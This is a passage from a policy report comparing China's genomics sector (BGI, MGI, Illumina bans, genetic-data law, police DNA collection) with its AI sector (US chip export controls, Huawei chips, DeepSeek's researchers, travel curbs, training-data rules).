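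Beijing went further in 2025. On 4 February the commerce ministry put Illumina on its "unreliable entity list", which allows officials to restrict a foreign company's trade and investment. Yicai Global's *Illumina is on China's Unreliable Entity List* (2025) reports that the ministry accused Illumina of interrupting normal business with Chinese companies and discriminating against them. The headline also mentioned that Illumina had lobbied the US Congress on a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology. On 4 March, after President Trump doubled tariffs on Chinese goods to 20 percent, China banned imports of Illumina's sequencers.

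MGI said the ban had made Chinese laboratories worry about supplies. The company was trying to fill the gap but could not yet judge how much new demand there would be (Yicai Global's *China's MGI Says Gene Sequencer Demand Has Surged Since Illumina Import Ban*). The same article cites the brokerage Guosen Securities, which found that reagents made up most of Illumina's $310 million in annual revenue in China.

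Illumina's sales in China fell by about 30%. Fierce Biotech's *Illumina sales flat in Q3 amid China headwinds* reports Greater China revenue of $52 million in the third quarter of 2025, against an average of about $75 million a quarter in 2024. The ban covered new machines, and laboratories that already owned Illumina machines still had reason to buy reagents for them.

China lifted the ban after eight months, on 10 November 2025, following a trade truce between the two governments. Illumina (2025) said that it was still on the list and that customers needed government approval to buy its instruments, and this was still the case when it reported its fourth-quarter results. The ban gave China leverage in a tariff dispute, while the approval requirement has outlasted the dispute and gives officials a say over every purchase. China could impose both because MGI's machines were available, whereas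 in 2010 a ban on Illumina would have hurt BGI most.

### How the United States responded to BGI and MGI

Most American restrictions on BGI came after it had acquired the technology. In 2020 and 2023, the Commerce Department put several BGI affiliates on its Entity List, which limits their access to American technology. The Pentagon keeps its own list of "Chinese military companies", and Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Update* (2026) reports that the June 2026 edition includes BGI Group, seven affiliates, MGI and the sequencing company Novogene. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the new names included Complete Genomics, a California company that another part of the US government had allowed BGI to buy thirteen years earlier.

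The Pentagon list became more important with the BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version, which Congress did not pass, would have barred BGI by name from working with federally funded medical providers. The enacted law names no company. It counts any biotechnology company on the Pentagon's list as a "company of concern", as Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2025) explains. Federal agencies may not buy such a company's equipment or services, contractors may not use them in federal work, and researchers may not spend federal grants on them. A private American laboratory can still use an MGI sequencer for work that involves no federal money.

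The Act's restrictions had not taken effect by early December 2026. The White House budget office has until 18 December 2026 to publish its own full list. According to Fox Rothschild's *New BIOSECURE Act Targets Foreign Linked Biotech*, guidance is due within another 180 days and new purchasing regulations within a year of that, and a ban takes effect 60 days later for companies already on the Pentagon's list. If officials use all the time available, the restrictions on BGI and MGI will begin around August 2028. The law gives companies designated later a five-year grace period for existing contracts, but BGI and MGI will not get one.

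A blunter measure took effect on 29 October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security added BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI to its list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. Customs officers now presume that the companies' goods involve forced labour and turn them away unless the importer can prove otherwise. According to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026), the department based the listing on alleged links to labour transfers and support for genetic testing and surveillance in Xinjiang. All three companies deny the allegations. MGI said that it would challenge the listing and that its American business was a "limited part" of its total business, according to Ma's *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

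*US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WGAU, places the ban in a wider contest, reporting that a week earlier the Treasury had proposed new limits on American investment in Chinese biotechnology, AI and supercomputing.

The import ban and the BIOSECURE Act may shrink MGI's foreign market, especially if allied governments copy them, but they can't take back the patents and know-how that BGI acquired in 2013. MGI would suffer much more if Washington could cut off parts that its machines need, which neither measure attempts. The United States acted much earlier in the process with AI chips.

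### Why AI developers could not buy their way in

China's AI industry did have something like the Illumina order. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, assembled a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which DeepSeek's engineers described in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). At the time, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, could sell its best products to Chinese customers, much as Illumina had.

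In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports to China of AI chips above a set performance level, and of equipment for making advanced chips. It has revised the thresholds several times since. Washington has at times allowed sales of weaker or older models, but it has kept the best chips off limits.

The resulting shortage shows in the size of training runs. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, compares the largest models of 2025 for which figures were public. Elon Musk's xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, while Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, roughly one thirty-third as many. Export controls are not the only reason for the gap. Luong cites an estimate that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025,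 while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate she cites puts the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion, still far below the American one. Chinese companies would probably have trained smaller models than their American rivals even without controls, but the gap would probably have been less than thirty-three-fold.

Chinese developers have coped partly by building models that need less computing power to train and run. DeepSeek helped popularize large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only the relevant part of their parameters for each fragment of text. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. BGI never had to make do with fewer machines in this way, because it could buy as many sequencers as its credit allowed.

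Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not import, because a data centre in another country could buy Nvidia's chips legally and let a Chinese laboratory use them over the internet. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed this option by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

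Moonshot appears to depend heavily on such access. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that the company expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all overseas computing. That is a worst case, since the rule requires licences rather than banning all access. After two weeks of enforcement, it is still unclear how strictly Washington will apply it. Still, a laboratory that needs a year instead of six months for each new model could easily fall further behind its American rivals.

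The largest difference from genomics is that no Chinese company can get the technology it needs by buying one foreign company, as BGI did in 2013. BGI bought Complete Genomics, which was small and losing money but owned a complete method for reading DNA. No single company owns everything needed to produce a leading AI chip. Nvidia designs its chips, but others manufacture them, and the finest circuits require lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells those machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to ship them to China. The fast memory beside the processor comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one, and the United States has restricted its export to China since December 2024.

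A Chinese bid for any of these companies would almost certainly fail. CSET asks whether the US committee would approve even the Complete Genomics sale today, and Washington's treatment of the company since the sale suggests it would not.

### Huawei's chips and the pressure to buy them

China could already design a usable AI chip before the export controls, whereas it had started from nothing in sequencers. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training AI in 2019, three years before the controls. But China has struggled to manufacture chips as good as Nvidia's in large numbers. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest layers in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and produces more faulty chips.

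Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 Ascend chips delivered nearly twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system, using nearly four times the electricity. It therefore used about twice as much electricity per calculation. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, for data centres that often use Chinese chips. At half price, the operator would pay almost nothing extra for Huawei's higher electricity use. But the operator would still need about three times as many chips for the same work, and Chinese factories have trouble producing them.

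Chinese authorities have now issued instructions to buy Chinese chips, which makes Order 551 a precedent for AI. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator, the CAC, had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In November 2025, Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones already installed. These orders are stricter than the 2021 sequencer guidance, which concerned government purchases, while the CAC's instructions applied to private companies spending their own money.

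The orders also came at a different stage. By 2021 MGI had been selling sequencers for six years, and a hospital that switched from Illumina could expect similar results at a competitive price. An AI developer that gives up Nvidia has to adapt software written over many years for Nvidia's chips, and needs more hardware to do the same work. Huawei gets steady income and demanding customers who report its chips' faults, both of which help it improve. Beijing is asking AI companies to fund that improvement while they try to catch up with American developers, who face no such requirement.

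## Where did the researchers come from, and did they stay?

BGI also needed people who could run its machines and interpret the results. Its four founders had trained abroad. Wang Jian held research posts at universities in Texas, Iowa and Washington from 1988 to 1994, then returned to China and started a biotechnology business, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Wang Jian*. Below the founders, BGI hired many new graduates from Chinese universities and trained them.

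The Wire China reports that a recruitment drive took BGI from under 1,000 staff to more than 3,000. The South China Morning Post's *HK to become world genomics research hub* puts the total at 3,000 in late 2010. About 1,600 of them were bioinformaticians, who analyse biological data with computers and statistics. Sumio Sugano, a professor at the University of Tokyo, thought they could make BGI the Apple or Google of genomics. "They are all under 30," he said, which was probably only a slight exaggeration, since the average age of BGI's researchers was 26 in 2011.

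### Why young graduates suited the work

The most detailed account of BGI's workforce is *Sequencing BGI* (Wang, Shen and Williams, 2020), which is based on interviews with 16 BGI directors, managers and researchers in 2010, 2011 and 2017. Because BGI gave access and the interviewees worked there, the account may be kinder to the company than one from former employees would be.

Most steps in a sequencing project change little between species, so a graduate who has learned one, such as preparing samples, can repeat it on the next genome. BGI grouped people by the technology they used rather than by academic discipline. An employee who had led work on duck genomes took over a falcon project. By 2017, BGI was also hiring computer scientists, and project leaders might spend a day explaining the biology to them before they started on a model. One BGI statistician thought biologists had more trouble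 learning to model than computer specialists had applying their models to biology.

BGI preferred to hire people before they had doctorates. Seventeen of the 30 students at its 2009 summer school joined the company. Managers told interviewers that established professors were hard to recruit and often struggled to fit in. BGI usually collected data in a promising area first and looked for findings afterwards, which left little room for a scientist who arrived with a theory to test.

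Young staff were also cheap. The South China Morning Post reported that BGI paid its specialists about a fifth of what American and European centres paid, and that labour usually made up a third of the cost of sequencing. If both figures are right, a Western centre paying the same number of staff at BGI's rates would cut its total costs by about 27 percent. By 2017, BGI's pay was "only average" for the industry. Wang and colleagues found that BGI kept staff by offering job security, a kindergarten and flats at less than a quarter of city-centre rents.

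Nature argued in a 2010 editorial that BGI had yet to show that its training gave people the range of skills that universities and industry needed. Fang Shimin, a Chinese campaigner against bad science, compared large-scale sequencing to a Ford assembly line.

The model looked weaker on open-ended questions. Zhao Bowen left school in Beijing at 17 to work for BGI, and by 2013 he was directing its research on the genetics of IQ, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside China's Genome Factory* (2013). The project made headlines but produced few findings. One failure proves little, but BGI had plenty of machines and enthusiasm and still lacked a good way to answer the question. BGI has kept the model anyway. In Pekingnology's *Big Science, Chinese Style*, a translated speech from 2025, the BGI executive Mei Yonghong predicts that "blue-collar" scientists may become the main force in discovery.

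### What the state offered returnees

Wang Jian returned to China in 1994, fourteen years before the Communist Party launched the Thousand Talents Plan, its best-known scheme for recruiting scientists from abroad. Most Chinese scientists who had left did not return. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) reports that about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who went to the United States for a PhD have historically stayed long term. Zwetsloot, writing for CSET, found that Chinese officials saw America's ability to keep these researchers as a serious obstacle to their technological plans.

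The plan offered each full-time recruit a one-off payment of 1 million yuan, plus research funding and help with housing, residence permits and schools. An employer, often a university, applied on the candidate's behalf. Candidates normally had to be under 55, have a foreign doctorate and a post comparable to a full professorship, and agree to work in China for at least six months a year. A later branch recruited scientists under 40, and many provinces and cities ran their own schemes, such as Shenzhen's Peacock Plan.

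These conditions covered a candidate's credentials and commitment to spending time in China. Employers were responsible for how recruits conducted their research, including He Jiankui, the returnee who created the gene-edited babies. Officials stopped publicising the plan in 2018, as American investigators began looking into scientists who had joined it without telling their US employers.

The schemes could supply a company like BGI with a few senior scientists, but not 1,600 analysts. China's universities contributed much more to BGI's expansion by producing biology and computing graduates whom the company could train.

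### The people who left BGI

One BGI founder, Yu Jun, stayed at the Chinese Academy of Sciences when BGI left it in 2007, and set up the academy's rival institute. Ruiqiang Li, a BGI vice-president, developed SOAP at BGI, a widely used program for matching short reads to a reference genome. He later left and founded Novogene in Beijing in March 2011, fourteen months after BGI's big Illumina order. Like BGI, Novogene built up a large staff of bioinformaticians.

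By 2016, Novogene had invested $20 million in Illumina's newer HiSeq X Ten system (Diagnostics World News, 2016). The system could sequence a human genome for about $1,000, and it made BGI's 128 machines look outdated. Novogene listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange in April 2021 and has served more than 4,000 customers in about 70 countries and regions, according to the exchange.

BGI's chief executive, Jun Wang, left in July 2015 to work on AI. According to Nature, he had founded BGI's bioinformatics department and filled it with young computer scientists. Rasmus Nielsen, a Berkeley biologist who had worked with him, called him "the brains behind the operation". Wang then founded iCarbonX, which planned to combine people's genomes with other health data and analyse them with AI. BGI's chief scientist, Yingrui Li, left the same year to co-found the company, according to the University of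 Surrey. Within a year, iCarbonX had raised more than $100 million, much of it from Tencent, which later became one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors.

BGI lost some of its best people this way, and Novogene became a strong competitor. The departures probably helped the Chinese state, because Li and Wang kept their new companies in China and the country no longer depended on one firm. In November 2015, BGI suspended sales of Revolocity, a large sequencer it had announced only five months earlier, but China's sequencing capacity kept growing because Novogene and others were buying Illumina's best machines.

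The gain had two drawbacks. Novogene's purchases made China more dependent on Illumina, until MGI offered a good alternative. Public money had also helped to pay for training the people who left, so Shenzhen may have subsidised a competitor in Beijing. Wang and colleagues report that BGI Group still got half its funding from government in 2017, and more of it from Shenzhen than from the central government. That share is much larger than the subsidies disclosed by BGI Genomics, the listed company, suggest, although the group also includes non-profit research bodies that the listed company does not.

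### Who writes DeepSeek's papers?

DeepSeek has a reputation for hiring young people from Chinese universities, as BGI did. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) tested that reputation by using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, adding the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

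| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations had never worked or studied outside China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China. In the first study, 31 of the 49 authors with experience in the United States had spent only one year there.

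The catalogue can easily confuse people who share a name. The 2025 study records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, but he studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China. It also places some DeepSeek authors at American hospitals. Errors like these probably inflate the American share. The 85 authors without known affiliations in 2026 may include many young people who had published little, most of whom probably trained in China. But the catalogue would miss foreign study by anyone who didn't publish while abroad. Overall, the home-trained share is more likely to be above 54 percent than below it.

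Zegart and Johnston object to calling DeepSeek's researchers inexperienced. In early 2025, the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, not far below the 338 for those listed on OpenAI's o1 system card, and the median for DeepSeek's 31 regular authors was 501. Citations are a rough guide to experience in a field that moves this fast, and much of the rise to 681 may reflect the popularity of DeepSeek's own papers. Still, the comparison makes it hard to call DeepSeek's researchers beginners.

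The 31 people who appear on every paper are better evidence of how much DeepSeek depends on a small group. The count was 31 for the first five papers and still 31 for all seven, so these are the same people unless the two studies matched names differently. Some may no longer work there, because DeepSeek's author lists can include people who have left. The paper on R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, named 18 core contributors among its 194 authors, and four of those 18 had been the only core contributors to an earlier paper.

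BGI could lose key people like Jun Wang and Yingrui Li and keep sequencing, because hundreds of others knew the routine. Training a frontier model includes routine work too, and DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 30 people who labelled data and 17 in business and compliance roles. But someone also has to decide which ideas from small experiments to trust in the full training run, and a wrong choice can waste weeks of scarce computing time. Experience matters more in that decision than in processing another genome, so frontier AI probably depends more on its best few dozen researchers than sequencing does.

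Nobody appears to have published a similar count for Alibaba or Moonshot. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and then earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, so his background is closer to that of BGI's founders than Liang's is. A researcher on Alibaba's Qwen model team led one of the top papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the largest in AI, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. That shows the team's quality but not where its members trained.

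Researchers also move between Chinese AI companies. Luo Fuli worked at Alibaba and then at DeepSeek, where she contributed to its V2 model, before joining Xiaomi to lead its model team. One career cannot show how common such moves are, but she took know-how from one company to another, as Ruiqiang Li did in genomics. A company new to AI can also learn a good deal without hiring anyone, from the papers and open-weight models that DeepSeek and its rivals release.

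### Going to America, and staying there

The Economist studied a random sample of 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 NeurIPS conference. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of the researchers had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Nearly 70 percent of those with undergraduate degrees from China were still there in 2025, more than double the 2019 share.

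Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, and the New York Times reported that 87 were still there in 2025. Seven of the 11 researchers Meta named as joining its new AI laboratory in 2025 were Chinese-born, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

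These findings fit together if fewer young researchers are leaving China. The Carnegie Endowment study found some signs of this, though it cautions that the data are limited. BGI's founders went abroad to learn genomics in the 1980s and 1990s, but young Chinese AI researchers have much less need to train abroad. Tsinghua was the most common affiliation among authors at NeurIPS in 2025, ahead of Google. China's AI companies now benefit more from researchers who never left than from returnees, whom the Thousand Talents Plan tried to attract.

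### Limits on travel

Beijing has begun to restrict the travel of some AI researchers. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers were asking senior researchers to hand in their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek. Academics and managers of state-owned companies had faced such controls for years (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*), but their use on private AI companies was new. In the spring, the government had also stopped the co-founders of Manus from leaving the country. Manus is an AI company founded in China that Meta had bought for $2 billion.

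New national rules on leaving and entering China, which took effect on 15 September, allow exit bans on people who break technology export rules and endanger the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The limits are not a total ban, and nobody outside government knows how many people they cover. The rules are published, but most of what is known about the approvals comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

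BGI's scientists seem to have faced nothing like this as the company grew. Jun Wang held posts at two Danish universities when he stepped down as chief executive, and BGI relied heavily on foreign collaborators. The difference may be because officials think they could lose much more if a leading AI researcher left.

Travel limits may keep current staff in China, but they also make returning less attractive for researchers abroad. The 80 DeepSeek authors with American experience are the most cited group in the Hoover Institution update, averaging 4,108 citations, and most now work in China. A researcher in California thinking of joining them has to consider whether he and his family could travel freely afterwards. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie's China centre, said of keeping talent that "carrots are more important than sticks".

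## Who collects the data, and who may use it?

The Chinese government restricted the movement of genetic data long before it asked AI researchers to hand over their passports. Since 1998, scientists have needed government permission to share Chinese samples with foreign partners. Inside China, BGI, health authorities and the police gathered DNA from tens of millions of people, many of whom knew little about what would happen to it.

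### A national gene bank run by a company

BGI's research institute operates the China National GeneBank in Shenzhen. According to CSET, the bank holds tens of millions of samples from people, plants, animals and microorganisms. It also has a database where researchers deposit and look up sequences.

The state helped pay for the bank but left BGI to find some of the running costs. BGI signed contracts with 11 firms to bring in customers for cell storage, according to Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times. One partner in Nanjing had a target of 300 cases for 2017 and delivered 17, so BGI ended the contract. The partner replied that BGI had told all 11 firms to stop promoting the service because advisers on its stock-market listing wanted to avoid the cell business. BGI then moved the work into a separate company. Liang Song, whose Beijing firm had signed up for ten years,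 objected that a single company should not control a state-funded public platform.

His complaint applies to the data as well as the freezers. The 2019 Regulation on the Management of Human Genetic Resources requires national sample stores and databases to be open to Chinese research institutes, universities, hospitals and companies, under terms set by other state rules. It also lets the state use stored samples for public health, national security and the public interest. A rival such as Novogene therefore has a legal basis to request access, but BGI employees would handle the request.

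### A test for pregnant women

BGI's largest known source of human data is a prenatal test called NIFTY. A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of her own DNA and of DNA from the placenta. A laboratory sequences a sample of these fragments and counts how many come from each chromosome. A foetus with Down's syndrome has an extra copy of chromosome 21, so the count for that chromosome is slightly high. Most of the fragments are the mother's, which makes the leftover data useful for studying adults.

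More than 8 million women had taken BGI's prenatal tests by July 2021, when Reuters published *Chinese gene company using prenatal tests to harvest data from millions*. Each test reads only about a tenth of the mother's genome, too little to reveal much about one person. But the tests cover different tenths, so researchers can combine them to study the whole genome across a population. *Genomic analyses from non-invasive prenatal testing reveal genetic associations* (Liu, Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) did this with data from 141,431 Chinese women. At any one position, the study would have had readings from roughly 14,000 women, enough to find genetic variants linked to height, body mass and twin pregnancies.

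BGI also re-analysed 1.93 million tests from 2016 and 2017 and found anomalies that might indicate cancer in 542 women. Their doctors diagnosed cancer in 41 of them. BGI had processed only 2.5 million tests in total by the end of 2017, so reuse was routine.

Reuters found that BGI and the Chinese military had produced at least a dozen joint studies on the tests since 2010. One BGI study used a military supercomputer to analyse the test data and singled out Tibetan and Uyghur women for comparison. The gene bank held data from at least 500 women who had taken NIFTY, some of them outside China.

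BGI said that it had never given NIFTY data to the Chinese authorities for national security or defence, and that the authorities had never asked. It also said that women sign consent forms, that it cannot match data to names, and that it destroys foreign customers' samples and records within five years. Reuters found no evidence that BGI had broken privacy agreements or regulations. However, the test's privacy policy allows BGI to share data directly relevant to China's national security, so its denial does not rule out future sharing. Four women in Poland, Spain and Thailand told Reuters they had signed the consent forms without realising that their genetic information could end up in China.

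Reuters found that BGI's data from the 141,000 women later went to a Chinese team studying how Uyghurs respond to drugs, so CSET's statement that BGI does not share the NIFTY data with other researchers is not quite right. Rasmus Nielsen, who advised on the 2018 study, ended a decade of work with BGI soon afterwards because Chinese law had restricted foreigners' use of the data.

### What the police collected, and whether BGI helped

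China's police began building a national DNA database in the early 2000s. By 2017 it held 44 million entries from 40 million people, and only 1.5 million of the entries came from crime scenes, according to Scientific American. Human Rights Watch reported that year that officers were requiring blood samples from people not suspected of any crime. Sara Katsanis, a genetic-testing researcher at Duke University, cautioned that many countries were expanding their police databases.

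The Chinese programme then grew well beyond ordinary crime-fighting. In late 2017 the Ministry of Public Security began collecting samples from selected men and boys across the country. *Genomic surveillance* (2020), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, estimated that the police had sought samples from 35 to 70 million people, or 5 to 10 percent of China's males, and that the full database held 100 to 140 million profiles. The police do not need a sample from every man, because fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons almost unchanged. With a family tree and one relative's sample, they can trace an unknown man to his family. A later ASPI update, *China's extensive use of genetic information sounds a warning*, found that more provinces had set up male databases but that the scale had otherwise changed little.

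Police in Tibet ran a separate DNA collection campaign, which Citizen Lab's *Mass DNA Collection in the Tibet Autonomous Region* (2022) described as a form of social control.

CSET says that BGI collected genetic data on more than 18 million people in Xinjiang on behalf of the state, but its only source for the number, Human Rights Watch's *China: Minority Region Collects DNA from Millions* (2017), does not mention BGI. Human Rights Watch had obtained official guidelines ordering the collection of DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from every resident aged 12 to 65. Local health authorities took blood samples during free medical check-ups and sent them to county police for profiling. The number comes from the state news agency Xinhua's count of 18.8 million people who attended the check-ups in 2017. The number of DNA samples may have differed, since the check-ups were not limited to people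 aged 12 to 65.

Human Rights Watch named Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company, as a supplier of some of the police's sequencers. China's foreign ministry has said the check-ups collected no DNA, which contradicts the Xinjiang government's guidelines.

The evidence that BGI companies supplied the police is stronger. ASPI named Forensic Genomics International among the firms that sold male DNA testing kits or databases to police bureaus, and the *BGI Group* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, copied from Wikipedia, lists it as a BGI subsidiary. When the US government sanctioned two other BGI subsidiaries in 2020, it cited what it called abusive DNA collection and analysis. BGI denies involvement in human rights abuses in Xinjiang. On this evidence, health workers and police collected the DNA in Xinjiang, and BGI, if it was involved, supplied equipment or did analysis.

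CSET also claims that BGI researchers used the Xinjiang data to study how genes shape faces, and that journals later retracted several of these papers. The two papers it cites, on facial features and height, were retracted in 2021 over ethics and consent. But the New York Times reported in 2019 that the scientists behind this research worked for the police ministry's forensic institute and the Beijing Institute of Genomics. CSET may have confused that state institute with BGI. Consent problems also extended beyond Xinjiang. In February 2024, the Guardian reported that another journal, Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine, had retracted 18 papers from China because the consent documents did not match the research.

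The police database would be of limited use to a company like BGI. A police profile records the lengths of a few dozen short repeated stretches of DNA, far less information than one NIFTY test contains. Those lengths are enough to identify a person but nearly useless for finding disease genes.

### What the law controls

China issued its first rules on human genetic resources, the legal term for human samples containing genetic material and the data derived from them, in 1998. The science ministry began approving international projects under these rules in 1999 and extended its permits to collection, trade and export in 2015, according to a ministry explainer republished by Chongqing Medical University. The 2019 Regulation replaced the 1998 measures. The law firm Ropes & Gray argued in *China's State Council Publishes New Regulations* (2019) that it made genetic resources a national security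 priority. The ministry's implementing rules added precise thresholds in July 2023.

| Activity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sampling more than 3,000 people for a population study | Permit |
| Sampling families with rare inherited traits, or isolated populations with unusual ones | Permit at any size |
| Storing samples as a platform for research | Permit |
| Research with a foreign partner | Joint application and permit |
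| Drug trial with a foreign partner for approval in China, with samples staying there | Notification |
| Sending samples abroad | Export certificate |
| Giving genetic data to a foreign organisation | Advance report and a backup copy for the state |
| The same, for genomes or exomes (the protein-coding parts) of more than 500 people | Security review |

Foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese samples. An institution counts as foreign if outsiders own at least half of it or can otherwise control its decisions. In joint projects, Chinese researchers must take part throughout and receive copies of all the data, and the partners must share any patents. Donors must agree in writing and may withdraw at any time, and an ethics committee must approve the work.

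These protections do not bind the police, because the regulation leaves samples taken to investigate crime to other laws. The National Health Commission, which has taken over the permits from the science ministry, repeats this exclusion for exports in its 2025 guide.

A Chinese institution that works with foreigners without permission faces a fine of 500,000 to 5 million yuan. The maximum is 10 million yuan for foreign organisations that break the rules and for anyone who buys or sells samples. If the illegal gains exceed 1 million yuan, the fine rises to between five and ten times the gains. Even a 5 million yuan fine would have been less than 0.2 percent of BGI Genomics' 2019 sales, so the more serious threat is a ban on handling samples, which can be permanent.

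### The penalties of 2018

On 24 October 2018, the science ministry published six decisions against companies and a hospital. The ministry had never before named those who broke the 1998 rules, according to a Nature report quoted by the privacy blogger Dissent (2018) in *China's crackdown on genetics breaches could deter data sharing*.

In a September 2015 decision, the ministry penalized a BGI subsidiary and Huashan Hospital in Shanghai for working with the University of Oxford without permission and sending genetic data abroad. Morgan Lewis' *China to Promulgate More Rules to Expedite Approvals for Genetic Resources Administration* describes this as the first penalty for illegally moving genetic information across the border. The ministry ordered the partners to stop the research, destroy the material and data, and suspend international cooperation, and the BGI unit halted 12 projects.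 The study of the genetics of depression had used data from more than 10,000 Chinese women, according to Instrument Business Outlook.

BGI's response seems to describe a different study. *BGI denies risk concerning DNA sequencing data leakage* (Lee, 2018) reports that the company told investors a Chinese team had analysed data from 140,000 women inside the country, and that nothing could therefore have leaked abroad. That number matches the prenatal research, not the Oxford project. BGI also said the penalty had not materially affected its business, though its share price fell sharply.

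In another case, the Suzhou unit of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec had exported 5,165 samples of human serum labelled as dog plasma, according to Shanghai Daily's *Human genetic material was illegally exported*. The ministry also punished AstraZeneca's Chinese business, the diagnostics firm Amoy Dx and the laboratory company Q2 Solutions. Lee calls the penalties fines, but the lawyers and Shanghai Daily mention only warnings, confiscations and suspensions.

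The ministry had already withdrawn permission from two approved projects in February 2018, including one between Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of California, Los Angeles (Liao's *Data Outflow Fears Spur China's Sci-Tech Agency to Kill 2 Human-Gene Projects*, 2018). Nicholas Steneck, who studies research integrity at the University of Michigan, said in IAPP's *China clamps down on genetic data sharing* that enforcing the 1998 rules went against the movement towards open science.

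Chinese institutions could therefore collect genetic data widely at home but needed state approval to share much of it abroad. Access inside China was uneven. The 2019 Regulation promises Chinese researchers a share of the national collections, but BGI has more control than any rival over who benefits from the gene bank and the prenatal tests.

### Does AI data follow the same pattern?

The planning ministry that approved the gene bank also oversees the National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023. The agency's job includes persuading government bodies and companies to pool data they keep to themselves. Its director, Liu Liehong, said in August 2025 that China had built more than 35,000 "high-quality" datasets totalling over 400 petabytes. Model developers may not be able to use most of these datasets.

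The state's direct contribution has been small, judging by one dataset that developers can use. In December 2023, the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body close to the internet regulator (the CAC), released about 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of Chinese text. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost 300 times as many. AI companies have had to gather most of their text themselves, much of it from the open internet. BGI, by contrast, got many of its samples through hospitals and was given a national collection to run.

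The rules on training data are also stricter about content than about ownership. Under the CAC's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent where the law requires it for personal information. A technical standard from 2024 requires them to reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political content the state forbids. They must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and 96 percent must pass. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company could train a model for internal research or for customers abroad without meeting them.

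Data export rules come closest to the genomics precedent. Since March 2024, companies have needed a CAC security assessment before sending abroad personal information on more than a million people, sensitive personal information on more than 10,000, or any data that officials class as "important". For genomes, the threshold is 500 people. Ordinary web text often falls outside these categories, so AI developers have more freedom than geneticists to move their data. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 4.8 petabytes of training data on hard drives so that their company could use Nvidia chips there.

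### Closed data, open weights

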